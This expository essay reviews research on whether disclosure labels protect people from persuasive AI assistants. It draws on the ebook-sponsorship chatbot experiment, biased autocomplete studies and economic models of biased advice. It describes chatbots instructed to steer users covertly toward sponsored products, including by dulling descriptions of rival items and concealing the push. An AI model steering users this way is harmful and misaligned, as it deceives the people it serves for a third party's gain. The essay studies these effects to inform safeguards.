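Werner and colleagues' results don't establish that noticing fails to protect people. The researchers asked about steering only after participants had chosen, and paid a bonus for the right answer. Some participants may have worked it out only when the question made them think back over the conversation, too late to change their choice. Noticing also wasn't randomly assigned, so those who noticed may have differed in other ways from those who didn't. For example, the assistant might have pushed harder in the conversations where people noticed.

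The 61% is also probably higher than it would be in ordinary use. All participants read that the assistant served a hypothetical seller who preferred to sell some books over others, and favouritism was easier to see with only two books to compare. The purchase was also hypothetical, so participants spent no money by following the assistant.

### Choosing a book to keep

In a larger experiment, reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American ebook readers to pick one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. The participants believed the choice was real. For each request, the chatbot retrieved the five closest matches, and the system randomly made one "sponsored". Someone who ignored the promotion would therefore choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

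Each participant used one of five versions of the shop:

- A search engine put sponsored books at the top of each page without saying so.
- A neutral chatbot showed the sponsored book first and gave every book its ordinary description.
- A persuading chatbot had instructions to push people strongly toward sponsored books and never to reveal this.
- A labelled chatbot had instructions to push just as strongly, but a warning told people beforehand that it would promote some books, and each of those carried a "Sponsored" label.
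- A concealing chatbot had instructions to persuade people without making them suspicious.

Each chatbot conversation used one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235B. After choosing a book, people answered questions about bias and decided whether to keep the book or take a dollar instead. The researchers then told them which books were sponsored and let them make that decision again.

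| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed bias | Accuracy among those who noticed | Kept the book | Change after learning the truth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 33.1% | −1.2 (not significant) |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 30.3% | −3.2 |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 37.6% | −5.2 |
| Labelled chatbot | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 38.7% | −5.0 |
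| Concealing chatbot | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 38.2% | −5.2 |

(Accuracy is the average share of the books people named as favoured that were in fact sponsored.)

Talking to a chatbot made little difference by itself, but instructing the chatbot to persuade nearly tripled the share of sponsored choices compared with the search engine. The result doesn't depend on one company's model. The share ranged from 47.6% with GPT-5.2 to 67.9% with Claude Opus 4.5, and no difference between models was significant after correction, although only about 80 people used each model.

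Most people noticed no bias. The true detection rate is even lower than the table suggests, because some people seem to report bias whatever they see. About 11% also reported it in the search engine and the neutral chatbot, where they were poor at naming the favoured books. Salvi and colleagues therefore combined noticing with accuracy, scoring anyone who noticed nothing as zero. On this score, detection was 17.9% for the persuading chatbot, 35.1% for the labelled one and 9.5% for the concealing one.

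Concealment made the chatbot less persuasive. The concealing chatbot kept its descriptions of the different books closer in length and tailored its praise less to the reader. It increased sponsored choices over the neutral chatbot by only about 40% as much as the openly pushy version did. But the share of people who noticed bias was not significantly higher than with the neutral chatbot. A company that cares about its reputation might well accept fewer sales to make bias harder to notice.

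The choice was real but not very important to most participants. The books cost $7.40 on average, and nearly two-thirds of people preferred a dollar to a book. For logistical reasons, the researchers paid people the price of the book instead of sending it, but participants didn't know this during the experiment. People may guard their judgment more carefully when the stakes are higher, such as when choosing a mortgage.

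Salvi and colleagues argue that the persuasion produced genuine conviction, since people who had talked to a persuading chatbot kept their books at least as often as the others did. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the keep rate combines people who chose sponsored books with people who didn't, and someone can feel sure of a choice because the persuasion is still working.

People's choices after they learned the truth are more informative. Of the 152 people who had kept a book recommended by the persuading chatbot's shop, 26 (about 17%) now took the dollar instead. With the search engine, 10 of 133 (about 8%) did so. The labelled group reacted much like the unlabelled one, with 23 of 155 (about 15%) giving up their book, although they had known from the start that the chatbot would promote some books. They evidently learned something from the fuller explanation that they hadn't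 learned from the label. But nobody could exchange their book for a different one, as a person who had corrected her judgment would probably want to do, so the experiment can't show how many would have chosen differently.

### How much the label could have helped

The label and warning lowered sponsored choices from 61.2% to 55.5%. This 5.7-point difference was not statistically significant after adjusting for the ten comparisons between versions (p = 0.47). Without the adjustment, the p-value is 0.10 and the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of 12.6 points to an increase of 1.1, so a modest benefit is quite possible. Salvi and colleagues had planned the experiment to detect differences of about 10 points, so it was likely to miss a smaller one.

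The label is much less likely to have had a large benefit. The persuading chatbot raised sponsored choices 38.8 points above the search engine, so a label that halved this effect would have lowered them by 19.4 points. The wider interval, which allows for the ten comparisons, extends only to a reduction of 15.2 points. Measured against the neutral chatbot instead, the effect is 34.4 points, and half of that (17.2) is still outside the interval. The best estimate is that the label removed about 15% of the persuading chatbot's effect, with an upper limit of roughly a third, or two-fifths on the wider interval.

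These calculations assume that the groups were comparable. Participants were not randomly assigned to see a label, since the unlabelled group took part in January 2026 and the labelled group in February. But both groups came from the same website and passed the same screening. A difference between them could hide a halving only if the February group were already nearly 14 points more inclined to choose sponsored books, which seems unlikely over three weeks.

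### Why shoppers resisted less than voters

In political conversations, the British intent disclosure and the American warnings cut attitude change by about half. Shoppers were much worse at resisting influence, a difference that needs explaining.

What the notices said may be part of the answer. The political notices told people something about how a chatbot persuades, such as by emphasising one side of an issue. The shoppers learned which books the chatbot would promote, but apparently not how it would promote them.

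Much of the influence may have come from what the chatbot wrote about the unsponsored books. It praised sponsored books in nearly every conversation, but differences in the amount of praise did not predict what people chose. The best predictors were caveats about the unsponsored books and flat, perfunctory descriptions of them. The models chose these tactics themselves, so the link with people's choices may not be causal. A reader who sees "Sponsored" beside a thriller can discount the praise for it and still find the other four books dull, because their descriptions carry no label that would make her suspect them.

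Shoppers also had less knowledge to use against the chatbot's claims. People discussing the minimum wage usually know some objections already, and a warning prompts them to use them. But a shopper who has never heard of any of the five books can't compare the chatbot's descriptions with anything she knows, so being suspicious doesn't help her judge which one she'd enjoy.

Many shoppers may instead have seen the promotion and accepted it. All five books were among the closest matches to what they had asked for, and the sponsored one was on average no worse than the rest. Choosing it therefore had little downside and saved them further searching. In the persuasion knowledge model, this still counts as coping. It would explain why 55.5% chose a sponsored book even though every sponsored book was labelled. It may also explain why only 39.9% of the labelled group reported bias, since a person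 might not describe an openly labelled advertisement as bias. The questionnaire didn't cover whether people had seen the label, so it can't separate those who overlooked it from those who didn't mind.

The experiments also measured different things, and a choice can stay the same while the attitude behind it weakens. For example, if the chatbot raises a reader's liking for one book from 6 to 9 while the others stay at 6, and the label halves that increase, she rates the book 7.5 and still picks it.

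This could matter for one reader, but it probably explains little across a whole group. In the multinomial logit, a standard model of choice, each book has an appeal score, and one extra point multiplies its odds of being chosen by about 2.7. If all the books start out equally appealing, the persuading chatbot must add 1.84 points to sponsored books for them to be chosen 61.2% of the time. Halving that boost to 0.92 would lower the share to 39%, far below the 55.5% observed with the label. The observed share corresponds to a boost of 1.61 points, so the label removed only about 13% of the boost. The model is crude because it assumes that all readers have the same tastes, but converting choices into appeal scores doesn't make the label look much more effective.

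People may also have misreported to defend an earlier answer, which would have made the political notices look somewhat more effective than they were. Shoppers picked only a single book, so they had no earlier answer to defend.

The most likely explanations seem to be the wording of the notice and how little shoppers lose by accepting the advice. An experiment could separate them by showing one group the ordinary label and telling another that the chatbot had instructions to make the unsponsored books sound worse. If the second group chose sponsored books half as often as the first, the ordinary label's wording was the problem. If the two groups chose them about equally often, people probably didn't mind being steered between books they liked about equally. The researchers could check this by making the sponsored book a clearly worse match.

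### When disclosure changes the advice

Human advisers don't always behave the same with and without a disclosure, as the adviser has so far. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment in which students estimated the value of coins in a jar. An estimator saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned money for accuracy. An adviser examined the jar closely and suggested a value.

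Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. Among the second kind, half worked with estimators who read about this conflict of interest next to the advice. According to Cain, the jars held $18.16 on average, and the average advice was:

| Adviser's incentive | Suggested value | Excess over the adviser's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimate | $16.48 | less than $1 |
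| High estimate, not disclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| High estimate, disclosed | $24.16 | more than $7 |

Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. An estimator who read the notice and took $3 off the average advice would have felt cautious but still ended up $3 too high. Without disclosure, she could have accepted the average advice and been only $2 too high. The estimators in the experiment discounted too little to offset the extra exaggeration. They earned less when they knew about the conflict, and the advisers earned more.

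The researchers suggest that advisers may inflate their advice because they expect people to discount it, and that disclosure may make advisers feel entitled to mislead because they have given fair warning. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, a later study by the same team supports the entitlement explanation, because people judged biased advice less unethical when it followed a disclosure. The evidence for deliberate inflation was mixed. Many advisers who changed their advice after disclosure exaggerated more, but a smaller group held back to keep their advice believable.

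The labelled chatbot in the book experiment showed no sign of either reaction. It used almost the same tactics as the unlabelled one, except that it occasionally presented sponsorship as a mark of quality. This isn't surprising, because both versions already had instructions to persuade strongly. The company that writes the instructions is a better parallel to the human adviser. If a label reduced sales, the company could tell its chatbot to push harder, and its managers might feel that customers had been fairly warned.

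Disclosure can help when people have something to compare the advice with. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people given one piece of conflicted advice took it almost at face value, but gave it less weight when they also had advice from somebody without a conflict. This seemed to work only under near-perfect conditions, when both advisers' interests were disclosed, the bad advice was clearly biased, and people received both pieces at the same time. A user with a single assistant has no second adviser, so these conditions aren't met. Many rounds of feedback also seem to teach people how to respond to a disclosure, but someone who buys a book or takes out a mortgage on bad advice seldom finds out what good advice would have been.

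### Labels on advertisements in real assistants

Commercial assistants have begun to carry advertisements, and their labels mostly follow those of search engines. Google puts advertisements in its AI search summaries under a "Sponsored" heading. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States. It said they would appear below the answer with a clear label, and advertisers would not influence the answer. In 2024, when Microsoft was already flagging advertisements in its chatbot, Werner and colleagues saw no consensus on what a company should mark as an advertisement in a conversation.

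A separate, labelled box is more like the ordinary paid placement in the book experiment, which had little effect on what people chose, than like the chatbot, which worked the promotion into its recommendations. The label therefore works as long as the company keeps its promise not to let advertising affect the answer. If the assistant also favours an advertiser in its answer, the box could increase that advertiser's influence, because a user who sees one labelled advertisement may assume that everything outside it is impartial.

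Users can't tell from a label whether an answer is independent. Salvi and colleagues suggest legally separating recommendations from commercial goals and having independent auditors inspect chatbots' instructions, so that protection doesn't depend on each user's ability to correct for influence.

### When the influence feels like one's own thinking

People find it especially hard to correct for influence when they don't experience it as coming from somebody else. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) gave participants a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side of an argument about social media. Most of the more than 1,500 participants did not notice the bias, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023). "The process of co-writing doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded," said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers.

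Naaman's team also ran the two later experiments in which a warning failed whether it came before or after the writing. Topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a 1-to-5 scale than people who did not. That is nearly an eighth of the scale, about the same as the British chatbot's effect of 12.6 points out of 100 when people saw no notice. Roughly three-quarters of the people who received AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

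Even people who accepted none of the suggestions moved toward the AI's position. When someone types "In my view" and the AI completes the sentence with an argument from the Eighth Amendment, she reads the argument even if she rejects it. She may then think that rejecting the wording proves the AI didn't influence her, and so see nothing to correct.

The failure of the warning given afterwards is perhaps more revealing. By then people had finished an essay and formed an opinion to match. To correct that opinion, they would have had to remember what they thought before, and many people have no settled view on standardised testing. Naaman says he now asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts, which gives him a record to compare with the result. His team's experiments, as reported, did not test this habit.

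Warnings may fail with autocomplete but work in political conversations because people can easily tell someone else's argument from their own. A chatbot's claims stay in its own messages, where a suspicious reader can examine them and object, while a suggested ending becomes part of the writer's sentence. The warnings may also have been too mild. Science News compares one of them to the line that ChatGPT can make mistakes, which prepares people for errors rather than for a one-sided argument. But Naaman describes a stronger warning in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, saying the team told people that the AI was going to be biased, or had been.

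### Whether discounting lasts

A person who successfully corrects for a message's influence may still be persuaded by it later. In 1951, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles attributed to either a trustworthy or an untrustworthy source. An article on atomic submarines, for example, was said to be from either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. At first, the articles were more persuasive when the source was trustworthy. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, partly because students who had dismissed an article now agreed with it more.

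Psychologists call this delayed rise in persuasion the sleeper effect. The usual explanation is that people forget a message's source, or stop connecting the message with it, sooner than they forget the content. A reader may later remember the claim that a medicine has few side effects but forget that she read it in an advertisement.

The sleeper effect doesn't occur reliably. A 2004 meta-analysis by Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín found it mainly when the arguments were strong and the reason to distrust the source also had a strong effect at first. It was also more likely when people learned that reason after the message. People who know the reason beforehand can doubt each claim as they read it and remember it as doubtful. Those who learn it afterwards have already absorbed the claims and can only doubt the message as a whole, so they more easily remember the message without the doubt.

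This favours notices that appear before a conversation, like the British card, over an explanation at the end. Chatbots do meet one condition for a sleeper effect, because the persuasive ones fill their messages with facts and figures, which people may remember longer than the notice. We can't tell from the book experiment whether this happens, since it covered a single shopping session. Researchers could test it by asking people for their opinions again a month later, with and without a reminder of the notice. If the reminder made people discount the message again, they would have forgotten the source, and if it didn't, they would have come to hold the opinion as their own.

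## When a rational listener can discount a biased adviser

The people in these experiments often corrected too little or didn't try to correct at all. Better reasoning would have removed some, but not all, of the influence on them. Economists have studied how much would remain by modeling a perfectly rational listener, who knows that advisers have motives and revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

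### Subtracting the bias

Suppose a woman wants to know how good a fitness tracker is on a scale from 0 to 100. Before she asks anyone, her best guess is the average for trackers of that kind, m0. The variance around this average is 100, so a typical tracker lies about 10 points from it. An adviser then gives her a score, which equals the tracker's true score plus a constant bias plus random noise from honest mistakes, with a variance of 50.

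She expects a bias of B points but isn't certain of it, and T is the variance of her uncertainty. She first subtracts B from the score. She then moves from m0 toward the result, but only part of the way, because some of the remaining gap may be noise or misjudged bias:

estimate = m0 + k × (score − B − m0), where k = 100 / (150 + T)

The weight k = 100 / (100 + 50 + T) is the share of the variation in scores that she attributes to real differences between trackers. If the true bias is b, her estimates will be wrong by k × (b − B) on average. The table gives this average error for several cases, and the last column gives her typical error (the root mean square) from all causes, including noise and her own caution.

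| Adviser and listener | True bias | B | T | k | Average error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased, not suspected | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | +6.7 | 8.8 |
| Biased, partly suspected | 10 | 4 | 50 | 0.50 | +3.0 | 6.8 |
| Honest, wrongly suspected | 0 | 10 | 50 | 0.50 | −5.0 | 7.9 |
| Honest, trusted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 5.8 |
| Biased, bias known exactly | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 5.8 |
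| No advice | – | – | – | – | 0 | 10.0 |

Partial suspicion cuts the average error from 6.7 points to 3, even though the listener guesses less than half of the bias. But if she suspects an honest adviser of a 10-point bias, she underrates every tracker by 5 points on average. If she can't tell biased advisers from honest ones and applies the partial suspicion in the second row to all of them, her average squared error is lower than a trusting listener's once more than about one adviser in five has the 10-point bias.

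If the listener knows the exact bias, she can subtract it and learn as much as she would from an honest adviser. A listener who suspects nothing still does better than one who gets no advice, because the biased score reflects real differences between trackers. She would be better off ignoring the adviser only if the bias were above about 12 points.

The formula also shows two ways to resist, which are subtracting a known bias and giving the advice less weight. Suppose m0 is 50 and the adviser gives a score of 70. A trusting listener moves up 13.3 points. A listener who knows of a 10-point bias subtracts it and moves up 6.7 points. A listener who doesn't know which way the adviser leans, but whose uncertainty T has risen to 150, gives the score a weight of one third and also moves up 6.7 points.

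Both listeners have halved the adviser's influence, but the one who only trusts the adviser less has also halved her response to the truth. If the tracker is really 80 and the adviser says 90, she moves up by 13.3 points, while the listener who subtracts the bias moves up by 20. We can't tell from the smaller attitude change in the British and American experiments which kind of resistance the notices produced. An intent disclosure at least gives people the direction of the bias, which they need in order to subtract it. A general warning mainly gives them a reason to trust less, unless they work out the direction themselves.

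### What a biased adviser can credibly say

Subtracting an adviser's bias works if the bias stays the same. But a human adviser may notice that his listener takes off 10 points and start adding 20, much as the advisers in the coin-jar experiment exaggerated more after disclosure. The listener would then learn to take off 20, and the adviser would add 30.

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analyse an adviser who knows a number that the listener doesn't. She chooses an action after hearing his message. He always wants her to choose a somewhat higher action than the one that is best for her, and both of them know this. Economists call his messages "cheap talk" because he can send any message without penalty and nobody can check it.

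In equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone, the adviser divides the scale into ranges and reveals only which range contains the truth. In 2021, Kono and Kandori corrected errors in the proof, but the theorem stands. Suppose that every tracker score from 0 to 100 is equally likely, that both sides' losses grow with the square of the error, and that the adviser would like the listener's estimate to be 12.5 points too high. He can then credibly say only "below 25" or "above 25". The listener then estimates the middle of that range, 12.5 or 62.5.

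The boundary falls at 25 because an adviser who sees a true score of 25 wants her to believe 37.5, which is halfway between her two responses, 12.5 and 62.5. If the true score is 20, he wants her to believe 32.5, which is closer to 12.5, so he honestly says "below 25". He can't credibly say "exactly 40", because if she believed such claims, he would also say it about a tracker that scored 27.5.

With a bias of 25 points or more, the adviser can't credibly say anything. With a bias under about 8 points, he can credibly distinguish at least three ranges. Crawford and Sobel show more generally that the listener does better as the adviser's interests get closer to his own, provided they settle on the most informative equilibrium. They might not, because there is also always an equilibrium in which the adviser babbles and the listener ignores him, as Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) point out in their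 survey of experiments, *Strategic Information Transmission*.

The listener therefore learns less from a biased adviser, but her estimate is still right on average. In the example, his advice reduces her typical error from 28.9 points to 19.1, while an honest adviser could have reduced it to zero. The adviser is also worse off, because her estimate is typically 22.8 points from the one he wants her to hold. It would be only 12.5 points away if he could commit to telling the truth.

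Real listeners are more trusting than this. In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2003) paired students at the University of California, Los Angeles. One student, the sender, saw a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent a message about it to the other, the receiver, who then chose a number from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by matching the secret number, while the sender earned most if the receiver's choice was above the secret number by a set amount that both students knew.

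As that amount grew, senders revealed less and receivers relied on them less, as the theory predicts. But when it was 4, the messages should have been worthless, with no correlation between what senders said and what receivers chose, and the actual correlation was 0.542. Receivers averaged 65.84 points, although they could have expected 71.59 by ignoring the messages and always choosing 5. One group played 31 rounds at this setting without clearly learning to do better.

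Ignoring the messages wasn't the best reply either, because many senders were more honest than they needed to be. When a sender said "5", the secret number averaged 3.25. Given the actual numbers behind this message, a receiver who took it at face value would have earned about 70 points, and one who subtracted 2 would have earned about 80. Discounting a message earned more than trusting or ignoring it, but the receiver needed a fair idea of how much senders exaggerated.

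Senders may have been so honest because they disliked lying. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, tested this explanation against the idea that people differ in how deeply they reason about each other. They found that the vast majority of truthful messages were also the sender's best reply, given what he believed about the other side.

Trusting listeners can be worse off when the audience also includes sceptical ones. Ottaviani and Squintani show that inflated language and deception result when some listeners take messages at face value and others don't. For example, an experienced traveller reads "world-class" in a hotel brochure as "adequate", but a first-time traveller may take it literally.

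People can discount a recommendation and still be influenced by it. In *Biased recommendations from biased and unbiased experts*, Chung and Harbaugh had an expert recommend one of two actions to a person who could also reject both. People partly discounted recommendations for the action that a biased expert favoured, but the recommendations still made them less likely to reject both. Chung and Harbaugh conclude that openness about an expert's incentives can improve communication but doesn't guarantee unbiased advice.

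### Persuading a judge who knows the method

In cheap talk, the adviser's influence is limited because nobody can check what he says. A persuader who uses real evidence can do better, even when the listener knows exactly what the persuader is doing. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge.

The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she minds both kinds of mistake equally, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. (In the model, she does what the prosecutor prefers when she is indifferent.) Before the investigation, she and the prosecutor both put that probability at 0.3. The prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the truth. He chooses the investigation, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but the law requires him to report the full result.

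The judge would acquit everybody if there were no investigation, and would convict only the 30% who are guilty if the investigation were perfect. The prosecutor does best with a test that, out of 100 defendants, flags all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A flagged defendant is then guilty with a probability of exactly 0.5, which is enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60 of the 100, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the test to get convictions.

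When the judge sees a flagged defendant, she correctly believes that the chance of guilt is 50%. The prosecutor has influenced her by deciding what she will find out, but he reports it truthfully, so she has no error to correct.

She is also no worse off than if she had acquitted everybody, which would have made 70 of her 100 verdicts right. With the prosecutor's test, she correctly convicts 30 people and correctly acquits 40, which is again 70. A rational listener can't do worse than this on average, because she could ignore any test that made her decisions worse. A perfect investigation would have given her 100 correct verdicts, though, so whether the prosecutor has harmed her depends on which alternative the test is compared with. The 30 innocent people she convicts have a clearer complaint, since they would have gone free without the test.

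Sales can work the same way. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that a car salesman might tell some customers that a car is wrong for them, because this makes the others more willing to buy. Ideally for him, each remaining customer is just convinced enough to buy. These customers haven't been fooled, but they are no better off than if they had gone elsewhere.

The prosecutor's success depends on commitment, meaning that he can't hide or alter the result after seeing it. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a persuader who can commit in this way gains at least as much as he would from any other way of communicating with the same rational listener, so 60% is the most the prosecutor can get in the example. They add that if persuasion systematically harms the people who receive it, those people are probably not fully rational.

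In the fitness-tracker experiment, chatbots with a hidden goal moved many people to worse options, but this doesn't prove that those people reasoned badly. A rational shopper who believes that most assistants are honest will follow their advice, and will sometimes end up worse off when she meets a dishonest one. In theory, her reasoning protects her only on average, over all the assistants she might meet, but the researchers had given two-thirds of the versions a harmful goal.

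### What it is worth to know the judge

In the example, the prosecutor knows the judge's threshold. Suppose instead that he knows only that half of all judges are lenient and convict when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5, while the other half are strict and require 0.75. Strict judges need not be unusual. Robertson adapted the example to a judge who experiences a wrongful conviction as a loss. If that loss is twice as large as the satisfaction of a correct verdict, her threshold is 0.75.

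To persuade a strict judge, the prosecutor needs a more accurate test, one that flags all 30 guilty defendants but only 10 innocent ones. The probability that a flagged defendant is guilty is then 30/40, or 0.75. The table shows how often each judge convicts.

| Prosecutor's choice | Lenient judge | Strict judge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate test for everybody | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| More accurate test for everybody | 40% | 40% | 40% |
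| Test chosen to suit the judge | 60% | 40% | 50% |

A prosecutor who can't tell the judges apart can win convictions in at most 40% of cases, by using the more accurate test. One who can tell them apart wins 50% on average. Knowing which judge he faces therefore raises his conviction rate by 10 percentage points, even though both judges know his motive and method and discount every result correctly.

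The whole gain comes from the lenient judge, because the strict judge gets the same test either way. When the prosecutor doesn't know the lenient judge's threshold, she gets the more accurate test, and 90 of her 100 verdicts are right. When he learns it, only 70 are right, and she convicts 30 innocent people instead of 10. She is still no worse off than if she had no evidence.

People can correct for slanted claims from a system that knows them well if they know the slant, but they can't recover evidence the system withheld because it could tell they would be satisfied with less. For example, a shopper who will buy a tracker after one good review may never see the detailed comparison that a more demanding customer would get.

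Frechette (2017) presented an experiment with real participants in which a sender chose a rule for reporting the colour of a ball, and the receiver saw the rule. After learning the colour, the sender could secretly change the rule, but the original still applied with a set probability. The researchers varied this probability to strengthen or weaken the sender's commitment. Participants understood how commitment worked, and more demanding receivers got more information. But the amount of information participants shared differed from the theory's predictions, so the 10-point gain is better read as an illustration than as a forecast.

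### Listeners who overlook what others know

People often know that an adviser has a motive but fail to ask how it shaped what he did. Eyster and Rabin (2005) developed a theory of this mistake in *Cursed Equilibrium*. Their "cursed" players correctly predict how often other people take each action, but underestimate how much those actions depend on what the others know. The name comes from the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction pays too much because she didn't consider why everybody else bid less.

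They illustrate it with a used car priced at $1,000. The car is equally likely to be a lemon, worth nothing to anyone, or a good car, worth $3,000 to the buyer and $2,000 to the seller. The seller knows which it is and will agree to the price only if it's a lemon. A rational buyer realises this and refuses. A fully cursed buyer sees no connection between the seller's willingness and the car's quality, so values the car at $1,500 and buys a lemon.

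Eyster and Rabin measure the error with a number, χ (chi), which runs from 0 for a rational player to 1 for a fully cursed one. Most people would be somewhere in between. The buyer values the car at 1,500 × χ dollars, so she buys it if χ is above two-thirds. In the experiments they analysed, any value of χ between 0 and 0.6 fitted the data better than full rationality did, except in one condition of one experiment.

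The same mistake makes it hard to interpret silence. Suppose half of all fitness trackers require a subscription, and an assistant always tells shoppers when a tracker doesn't require one but says nothing when it does. If it recommends a tracker without mentioning subscriptions, a rational shopper who knows this habit concludes that the tracker requires one. A shopper with a χ of 0.5 would put the probability at only 75%, and a fully cursed shopper would ignore the silence and stay at 50%.

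*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a disclosure experiment in which senders could reveal or withhold private information in a simple game. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers weren't suspicious enough of the silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and those who expected less suspicion withheld more.

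Cursedness doesn't explain every kind of excessive trust. A fully cursed listener sees no link between what an adviser says and what he knows, so she would ignore his unsupported claims instead of believing them. Some of Cai and Wang's trusting receivers seem instead to have assumed that senders were telling the truth. Others went a step further and subtracted the full difference in interests from each message, which was too much when the sender was honest.

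The theory fits AI assistants best when an assistant gives true facts and leaves others out. Readers can check the facts and may be right to believe them, but they err in treating the selection as unrelated to the assistant's instructions. Eyster and Rabin acknowledge that their theory makes unrealistic predictions in some settings and that its results can depend on how one writes down the game, so no single value of χ would describe how well people interpret what a chatbot leaves out.

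### Where real conversations differ

In all of these models, the listener knows more than a chatbot's user does. The cheap-talk listener knows how far the adviser's interests differ from hers, and the judge knows exactly how the test works. A user sees one conversation and none of the answers the assistant would have given if the facts had been different. A company's instructions resemble the prosecutor's commitment in that the company writes them before the conversation begins. But the user usually can't read them, and the company can change them without telling her. The British card put people closer to the judge's position by quoting from the chatbot's instructions, but it couldn't show them which facts the chatbot would leave out.

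The discounting formula also treats the adviser's message as a single score, but a shopper in the book experiment had to correct five descriptions, only one of which was labeled.

The argument that a rational listener can't end up worse off assumes she can ignore the adviser. To do that, she must know what she would have thought without him, which the people who wrote essays with a biased assistant apparently couldn't reconstruct. The argument also assumes that her aims stay fixed. The judge's threshold is the same before and after the evidence, but a chatbot that makes a shopper feel guilty or hurried may change how much proof she wants before buying. If her standards change during the conversation, the argument has no fixed measure of whether she gained or lost.

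Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the listener can't pass on private information before the persuader chooses his evidence. A lenient judge would benefit from hiding her leniency or pretending to be strict, since she would then get the more accurate test. She would also benefit from a second source, because a judge who is exactly undecided gains from even a little more evidence. Users of an assistant reveal their thresholds, because good advice depends on knowing their budget, their worries and what would settle the matter. A biased assistant can use the same details to judge how little evidence will be enough.

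## What happens when the persuader knows the user

An assistant that stores what users tell it has more information about them at the start of each new conversation, while they may still know nothing about its instructions.

### What each side learns

In a shop, the salesman (the "agent" in the persuasion knowledge model) and the customer (the "target") learn about each other at the same time. While he finds out what she can afford, she sees his name badge, overhears him using the same line on somebody else, and notices which brand he keeps coming back to. Someone who uses an AI assistant every day also learns things about it, such as how long its answers are and which mistakes it tends to make, but these reveal little about what the company behind it wants.

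An assistant can quickly accumulate knowledge about a user. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined ChatGPT's memory, a feature that saves details from one conversation for use in later ones. Eighty regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, obtained their records under European data protection law and donated them. The records contained 2,050 memory entries about 65 of these users, or roughly 32 each. ChatGPT created 96% of the entries without a detectable request to remember something.

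An AI classifier found psychological information, such as a user's emotions, wishes or beliefs, in 52% of the entries. One entry recorded that a user feared failure, particularly in major career decisions. The classifier also found health information about 35% of the participants, but this figure is approximate because the classifier agreed with human coders only 74% of the time when sorting personal data. Users can read and delete their entries, but the entries don't show how the assistant will use them.

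### The Knowledge-based Persuasion Model

Friestad and Wright had human persuaders in mind. Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel (2026), in *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans*, adapted their ideas to AI systems that hold conversations. The result, the Knowledge-based Persuasion Model, separates three kinds of knowledge that such a system can use:

- Self-knowledge covers the system's own role, personality and abilities, such as an instruction to behave as an assertive fitness coach.
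- User-knowledge is the user model: what the system has inferred or been told about the person.
- Context-knowledge covers the rest of the situation, including the subject under discussion and ways to persuade.

Vonschallen and colleagues call all three "agent knowledge" because the agent has them. In the older model, the same term means what the target knows about the agent.

In the new model, a system's knowledge shapes what it says and how it says it. This affects what the user thinks of the system and its message, which in turn affects whether she changes her mind or behaviour. The system gets some of this knowledge from training and some in the conversation, from instructions, stored memories or a search. A company can therefore change how its assistant persuades by giving it different information about the user, without retraining it.

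In a first test, 113 people divided resources in decisions about fitness, nutrition and investment, talked to a chatbot based on GPT-4, and could then revise their choices. They followed the chatbot's recommendations more when it had information about them, including their demographics, their tendency to conform and transcripts of their earlier conversations. Information about the topic also increased the chatbot's influence, but instructions about its personality had no significant effect. Vonschallen and colleagues treat these results as preliminary because the experiment was small and left out the chatbot's persuasive behaviour, which is the middle step in the theoretical model.

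A related study, *Never say never* (Vonschallen, Häusler and colleagues, 2026), had ChatGPT encourage an imaginary patient to attend physiotherapy. Twenty-seven observers found the dialogues more persuasive when ChatGPT was told that the patient was 85 and used to be an administrative assistant. However, the observers were rating attempts to persuade someone else.

The model explains the system's side of the asymmetry better than the user's. It treats people's understanding of persuasion as only one of many background characteristics, alongside culture and motivation, and doesn't explain how people might come to recognise a system's tactics.

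### Learning about tactics in private

People probably learn to recognise many persuasion tactics by seeing them repeated and by talking about them. A shopper who sees the same "closing down" sign at a carpet shop in March and again in September learns that such signs may be false. She can also warn her neighbour, who has walked past the same shop.

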